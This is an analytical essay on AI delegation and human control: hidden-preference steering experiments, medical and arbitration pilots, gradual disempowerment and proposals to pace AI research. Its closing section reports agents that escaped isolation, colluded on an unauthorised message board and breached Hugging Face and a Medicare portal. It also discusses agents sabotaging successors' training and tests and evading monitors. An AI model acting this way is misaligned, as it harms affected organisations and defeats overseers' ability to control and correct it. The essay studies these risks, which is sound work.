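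Anthropic found that customers who use its coding agent similarly decide what to build and let the agent decide how. Inside the company, people seem to be handing over more of the implementation decisions first.

People at Anthropic also decide whether the company has crossed its own safety thresholds, though outsiders can argue about the timing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that one threshold applies when the company sees or expects progress twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI helped much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra read METR's assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In a securities filing in early November, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section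 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had also found it plausible that the company's July models were past an early warning threshold.

No AI system had formal authority over any of this. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve "certain decisions", but hasn't said which.

### Are people's remaining decisions real ones?

A manager who approves an agent's proposal may be choosing between options the agent has already narrowed down. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time.

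Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They worked with Anthropic's coding agent and then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five choices they faced:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
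| --- | --- | --- |
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare how their results changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the programme | Expand it |

Both options were defensible each time. A coin flip determined which one the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

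The 86% applies to the first four choices. If analysts choose an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% when the agent favours the alternative, the agent's preference changes the outcome in

86% − 14% = 72%

of cases, which matches the effect the researchers measured. By the test described earlier for whether a reviewer is really deciding, the agent settled most of these choices.

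The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance. But the first four choices affected the estimate analysts based that recommendation on. The agent's preferences on those four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common answer would have predicted 61%. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory. If it is right, an analyst could weigh the final decision independently and still base it on a number that the coin flips had helped produce.

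When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The analysts may not have been careless, since accepting a colleague's preference between two equally good options saves time and does little harm. The agent also improved the work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The trial was small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. Spending an hour on an imaginary cooperative is also very different from deciding whether to release a real model, so we can't infer from the 86% how often executives would accept an agent's proposal.

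Two other studies suggest that people fail to notice bad advice, as well as accepting harmless preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people rated options in financial and emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. These advisers shifted people's preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, yet more than three-quarters of the people they advised called them helpful. Most of the choices were everyday ones, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and the participants weren't acting as professional reviewers.

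The second study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Qianou Ma and colleagues, 2026), gave 20 professionals the same AI agent and the same data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, which meant they finished less. Real authority therefore seems to take time even when the person is competent, so a company that expects its reviewers to keep up with its agents is asking them to give up some of that authority.

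### Diagnosis, prescriptions and arbitration

Outside the AI companies, general AI has often met professions with licences and established duties.

An AI system clearly outperformed generalist physicians on simulated cases in a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026. Both could ask questions and order tests, and the physicians could use reference materials. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Microsoft's 2025 test, in which the physicians had no reference materials, probably exaggerated the gap.

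The study gave the system no authority over patients. A doctor who uses such a system can reject its diagnosis and remains responsible for the final one. Because the AI and the physicians worked separately, the results can't show how often doctors would overrule the system or whether they would be right to.

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which AI software from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The list left out drugs for pain and ADHD, among others. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software could renew drugs in that class without a doctor's review. It was supposed to send uncertain cases to a doctor, and a pharmacist could still question a prescription.

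When the pilot launched, the best evidence of how often doctors might overrule the software was a company test on 500 urgent-care cases. The software's treatment plan matched the doctors' in 99.2% of them, or all but about four. But the test measured agreement rather than how often doctors overrule the software in practice, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. The pilot delegates a fairly easy decision, since a doctor has already chosen the drug.

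The American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with construction disputes argued entirely in writing, and both sides must agree to use it. The AI assesses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator can change and must approve before it takes effect.

The arbitrator has formal authority over every case, but at launch there was no record of how often arbitrators changed drafts. Their review matters because the human arbitrator is often the last person who can correct an ordinary mistake. American courts can usually set aside an arbitration decision only for serious problems such as corruption.

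### Does the earlier pattern fit?

The earlier cases suggested that organisations delegate fastest where waiting for a person is a serious disadvantage, mistakes do little damage or are easy to measure, and those who gain from the machine decide whether to use it. Coding inside AI companies fits this pattern well. Automatic tests catch many errors, engineers can usually undo a bad change, and no licensing board has to approve the machine's use. If a session spends 80% of its time waiting for a person, it would finish five times as fast without the wait. The company as a whole would gain less, because one person can keep several agents busy and computing power is limited.

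Decisions about releasing models also fit the pattern. A company makes few of them, so human approval takes little time, and a mistake could be serious. People have also stayed in charge of diagnosis and arbitration, as the pattern predicts. Utah's pilot suggests that the law had been limiting software's role in prescription renewals, because software got more authority once the state allowed it. But the state also chose a task with modest risks, so the change in the rules can't be the whole explanation.

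Safety review is an exception to this pattern. Missing a dangerous agent could lead to great harm, and the mistake may be very hard to notice, so one would expect companies to have been slow to delegate this work. They delegated most of it anyway, because there were too many transcripts for people to review them all and the companies chose to keep producing them. Similarly, in stock trading, nobody could approve each order once machines were sending thousands.

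In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that tasks are easier to delegate when someone can easily check the result, and need stricter limits when nobody can undo the result. That helps explain why people delegated coding to AI first. But one of their examples of an irreversible task is a financial trade, which firms handed to machines long ago. Trading firms could do that because they can cap the possible loss in advance. It is much less clear how an AI company would cap the harm if a monitor misses a dangerous agent.

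## Would the same brakes hold against general AI?

The earlier brakes mostly slowed machines that did one job, or part of one. General AI can also do many of the tasks people would otherwise fall back on. Anyone with a phone can use it without going through a hospital or a bank. These changes weaken some brakes much more than others.

### The part of the job that machines can't do

Radiologists have kept their authority partly because no software can read the full range of scans. General AI threatens this protection most directly. If AI can do 60% of the tasks in a job and each year learns to do half of the rest, people's share falls from 40% to 20% after one year and to about 1% after five.

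People may keep the last tasks much longer than that. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data makes machines more productive and able to do new tasks. Even if machines eventually do everything, people's share of the tasks shrinks as a power law, which is much slower than halving every year. Under one such law, a share of 40% after 5 years would fall to 20% after 10 years, 10% after 20 and 5% after 40. But wages in the model stagnate in the long run, so people could keep some tasks for decades without gaining much from them.

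Fagan (2026) explains in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that no corporation has eliminated its managers' discretion, because nobody can foresee everything a business will face and write rules for it. That is a good reason to keep managers rather than replace them with a program that follows fixed rules, but a weaker one if the replacement is a general AI that can also respond to surprises.

### Liability, national law and professional power

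Vendors can take over a hospital's liability for mistakes, and the largest AI companies could afford to do this for far more tasks than the maker of an eye-screening tool could.

However, general AI is harder to insure because its errors can affect many industries at once. An insurer can normally offset a bad year for hospitals with a good year for law firms. If both use the same model, one faulty update could harm patients and cause firms to lose lawsuits in the same week. Vendors will probably cover small, frequent mistakes, which they can count and price, long before they cover disasters that could bankrupt them. Liability should therefore slow delegation longest where a single failure could do enormous damage.

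Liability also requires somebody to sue. Fagan imagines software that writes and sells a newsletter, and continues after everyone has lost track of its owner. Fagan would give ownership of such software to the first person who takes control of it, and would pay a bounty if nobody wanted to. That would give future victims someone to sue, but it would do less for people the software had already harmed.

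Regulation can put a country behind foreign competitors in some fields but not others. Taxi rides are local, so New York can keep driverless taxis out without losing the business to China. But a country could lose its lead in AI if its rules slowed research. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "wins". A government that believes this has a reason to remove any rule that slows its own companies.

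In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reply that accidents from careless use of AI happen mostly in the country using it, so governments have their own reasons to prevent them. They compare AI with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, which met strong local opposition. The comparison works for AI in hospitals and taxis, but it doesn't cover military AI, which they leave out of their analysis. They also worry less about races to develop AI than about races to use it.

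Professions lose influence when people bypass them, as millions already do by asking ChatGPT about their health. A profession's reputation can also suffer before a machine replaces any of its members. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models a developer that profits by publicly demonstrating a machine before licensing it, because the demonstration makes the human alternative less valuable.

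A profession's legal powers, such as the right to prescribe, last until legislators change the law, even if people stop admiring the profession. General AI also threatens many occupations at once, which gives their members a reason to act together that loan officers never had. Doctors and lawyers could form a powerful coalition, although each group might also want cheap AI in the other's field.

People will probably still want to watch human performers after almost any improvement in AI, but that preference is a reason to keep humans in control of only a few decisions. For example, it gives hardly anyone a reason to insist that a human choose a drug company's next experiment.

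### The rising cost of waiting

Competition puts pressure on all these brakes, and the pressure grows as machines get faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, explains why. If a share *a* of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process runs

1 / (1 − *a*)

times as fast. That is ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, ten of which people spend reviewing and approving the work. Cutting the review to five days saves 5% of the time. Now suppose AI does the other 90 days' work in an instant. The project then takes ten days, all of them review, and cutting the review to five days halves the total time. Keeping the full review therefore slows the project proportionally much more than before. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this disadvantage is greatest when AI companies expect an early lead to become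 permanent.

Anthropic's AI sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. Even if the AI worked instantly, a session would finish only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast, compared with five times as fast without the waits. A company in that position could be strongly tempted to reduce human involvement, because it can gain far more speed that way than by buying faster chips.

Human checks between two automated steps may be especially vulnerable. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out the adjacent steps. In their model, firms can gain by letting AI run several steps in a row. A human check partway through interrupts that sequence.

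But speed isn't always worth the risk. Suppose a final review delays a product by one day, which costs the company $200,000, and one review in 500 prevents a failure that would do $1 billion of harm. The review prevents an average of $2 million of harm, ten times what it costs. If better AI reduces the chance of failure to one in 10,000, the average falls to $100,000 and the review is no longer worth the delay. The company may drop the review much sooner, because it counts only the harm it expects to pay for. If it would pay for 5% of the damage, the review is worth only $100,000 to it even when the chance of failure is still one in 500.

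Removing people also saves little time when another step takes much longer. If a drug trial takes six years and a committee needs a month to approve the result, abolishing the committee saves just over 1% of the time. Work done quickly but badly may also have to be redone, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for.

### Keeping control without approving everything

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades because organisations have to change before they can benefit from it. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures, since factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

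They don't expect requiring a person to approve every action to last as a general way of controlling AI. They argue that the person usually becomes a rubber stamp or the company loses to a less safe competitor. But they think people can keep control through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, limits on what a system can access, and designs that make actions reversible. More and more jobs would then consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it. They expect other fields to follow stock trading, where people gave up individual decisions but still set the limits.

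They also expect the market to punish careless companies. Waymo was cautious with its driverless cars and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks, and Uber had to sell its driverless unit. Their counterexample is social media, where it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm, and regulators were slow to act. AI that companies use internally looks more like social media in this respect, because outsiders see so little of it.

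In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they hadn't seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. AI companies delegate most safety review to AI, which now looks like an example of such adoption. This case may be unusual because these companies build the technology and need nobody's permission to use it.

Another of their predictions, that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, now looks less secure. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from the site Metaculus. AI has not clearly overtaken the professionals in that comparison, but their lead fell from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26 points by summer 2026.

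Economists have a different argument for why people might stay important. In an "O-ring" model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, one bad step can ruin the whole product. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a drummer who is mostly on the beat and a programmer whose code only partly works.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over some tasks has more time for the others. Suppose a job has three tasks and a worker has 30 hours. The worker's quality on a task is 60% with 10 hours, 80% with 15 and 95% with all 30. Multiplying the three qualities gives the quality of the finished work:

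| Machine's quality on each task | Machine does none | Machine does one | Machine does two | Machine does all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 22% | 38% | 34% | 22% |
| 90% | 22% | 58% | 77% | 73% |
| 98% | 22% | 63% | 91% | 94% |

A machine no better than the hurried worker still helps if it takes one task, because the worker can then do the other two more carefully. A 90% machine should take two tasks, and the worker's remaining task then matters much more, because good work on it is no longer wasted on a poor product. This is why Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise when machines take over only part of a job.

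But a 98% machine should take all three tasks. In this example, the worker's contribution becomes more valuable as the machine improves, then loses its value once the machine passes 95%, the best the worker can do. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that a job is safe. They also wouldn't show who makes the decisions, since a company can pay someone well to carry out a machine's plan.

Supporters of the "normal technology" view have since added conditions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, Narayanan doesn't expect any single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly.

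Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) predicted in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI would keep improving quickly but that people and organisations would still set the pace of change. They reported that expert reviewers had firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, and they saw a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended work and on tasks with checkable answers. They expected many brakes to hold for some time but did not think all of them should, and they criticised people who resist driverless cars despite the cars' better safety record.

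### How people could lose control gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any AI trying to seize it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures have served people largely because they needed people to take part.
2. AI becomes a more competitive alternative in almost every role, from office work to companionship.
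3. Organisations that insist on using people lose to those that don't.
4. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits instead of wages, so they have less reason to represent their citizens.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which removes more of the brakes.
6. People become less able to organise against the change, and eventually can't reverse it.

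As an example of the fourth step, a strike that halves wages costs a government 40% of its revenue if taxes on wages provide 80% of that revenue, but only 5% if they provide 10%. In the second case, the strikers still have the same votes, but much less power between elections.

The earlier cases, especially the speed race between market makers, support the third step best. They provide much less evidence for the later steps. Lenders and traders automated while society still needed human workers, so nobody could observe what happens when that need disappears.

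Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in this story only makes things worse. People in it hardly fight back, although history suggests that they would organise and that the conflict could slow, split or reverse the spread of AI. App drivers' victories over robotaxis in New York and Massachusetts fit this objection. But resistance can also speed up automation, as the lift operators' strike probably did.

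The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI that reliably served their interests might give them more control over their lives. The essay also suggests that society could deal with problems as they appear. Its author's personal guess, which is not based on data, is that these risks are a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by extreme concentration of power or by AI with the wrong goals.

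One reply is that most AI will serve organisations, which serve people less faithfully than they seem to. A bank's AI could do exactly what the bank wants and still be bad for borrowers. Some people have therefore proposed giving everyone a loyal AI representative. A commenter on *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* asks what would happen if governments had much more powerful representatives. An ordinary person's AI might lose the argument to a government's AI, or be persuaded by it.

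Much depends on whether people can take back control of decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation isn't permanent disempowerment if people keep effective rights to decide, can replace the system, and have institutions able to change the arrangement. Those options can disappear without anyone abolishing them. Fully automated car lenders were legally free to use human underwriters during the pandemic, but they had none.

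Individuals can also hand over too much of their own judgement. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that its AI was undermining users' judgement about their beliefs, values or actions, and found that the potential for this appeared to be increasing. This is much less serious than losing control of a government, but people who rely on AI to form their opinions would be less able to notice and resist the later steps the argument describes.

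### Can rivals agree to keep a brake?

If competitors would all remove a brake for fear of falling behind, they might do better by agreeing to keep it. According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

This was a fairly easy agreement to make. A mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it, so each side has a strong reason to keep a person in charge whatever the other does. Deterrence can also still work when a decision takes a few minutes, if some weapons would survive an attack. But the statement includes no inspections and covers only the final decision. If software detects the attack, assesses it and recommends a response, a president with five minutes to choose may keep formal authority but have little real control.

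AI research is a harder case because each side expects to gain by moving faster and can't easily see how much the other has delegated to AI. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading AI companies would have to assess their models' risks, have outsiders test the models and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

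The 90-day wait would slow research proportionally more as the rest of the work got faster. If building a model takes 180 days, the wait makes the process 1.5 times as long. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the wait makes it four times as long. The wait would therefore slow research most when people most needed time to understand it, but that is also when companies would have the strongest reason to evade the wait.

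An American law would stop American companies from undercutting each other, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that rivals can match the leading models within months. A four-month lead would cover one 90-day wait but not two in a row. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose broad restrictions on AI companies and would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving hospitals' computer security. But their argument is mainly about stopping criminals from getting dangerous AI. A wait that gives a company's own staff time to check a new model can be useful even if rivals catch up.

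David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for instance by adding costs that smaller competitors can't afford. Compulsory testing could have that effect if the law covered small companies. The waiting period seems less likely to protect the leaders, because it applies to the models that keep them ahead. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, also suspect self-interest behind AI leaders' calls for a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A company's motives are a good reason to examine its proposal closely, but they don't show that the proposal is wrong.

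So far the US government has relied on voluntary commitments from companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

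Auditors could make it harder for a company to drop a safeguard secretly. But they can only check whether a company follows its rules, and none of these deadlines requires a person to approve any decision. Much will depend on the January standards and what happens to a company that ignores them.

### If the AI resists control

All these brakes depend on the machine stopping when people withdraw its permission. A credit score can't keep itself in use, and a chess engine can't get into a tournament that bans it unless a person helps. The earlier fields therefore offer no evidence about whether the brakes would hold against an AI that works around its limits.

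AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reported that another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government learned of it only in September.

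Neither case shows an AI trying to take permanent control. Pistillo and colleagues count incidents like these as "bounded" loss of control, meaning that people can still contain the damage, perhaps with great difficulty. They worry more about an agent with the wrong goals that helps build its successor. It could tamper with the training so that the successor shared those goals, or sabotage the tests that would reveal them. Each generation would then be more capable but no safer. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave.

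Liability, licensing and the threat of a strike do not directly affect such an agent and can only make its owner more careful. Sign-off may not help either if the reviewer relies on the agent's own account of its work.

The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as limits on access, are more promising because they don't depend on the AI having good goals. But the isolation that failed in the Hugging Face attack was one such control. A capable agent can look for gaps in the defences, unlike an ordinary software fault. If 700 agents each make one forbidden attempt and a monitor has an independent 99% chance of catching each attempt, about seven still get through. The other 693 or so set off alarms, so the outcome may depend on how quickly someone responds.

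People also need to be able to manage without the AI after they stop it. Pistillo and colleagues quote one AI company's admission that its teams may accept code changes "they don't fully understand", and OpenAI's warning that people could become unable to oversee research for the same reason. A company in that position could still switch its agents off, but its staff might be unable to find what the agents had changed or to keep essential systems running while they looked. Managers would then have a strong reason to switch the agents back on.
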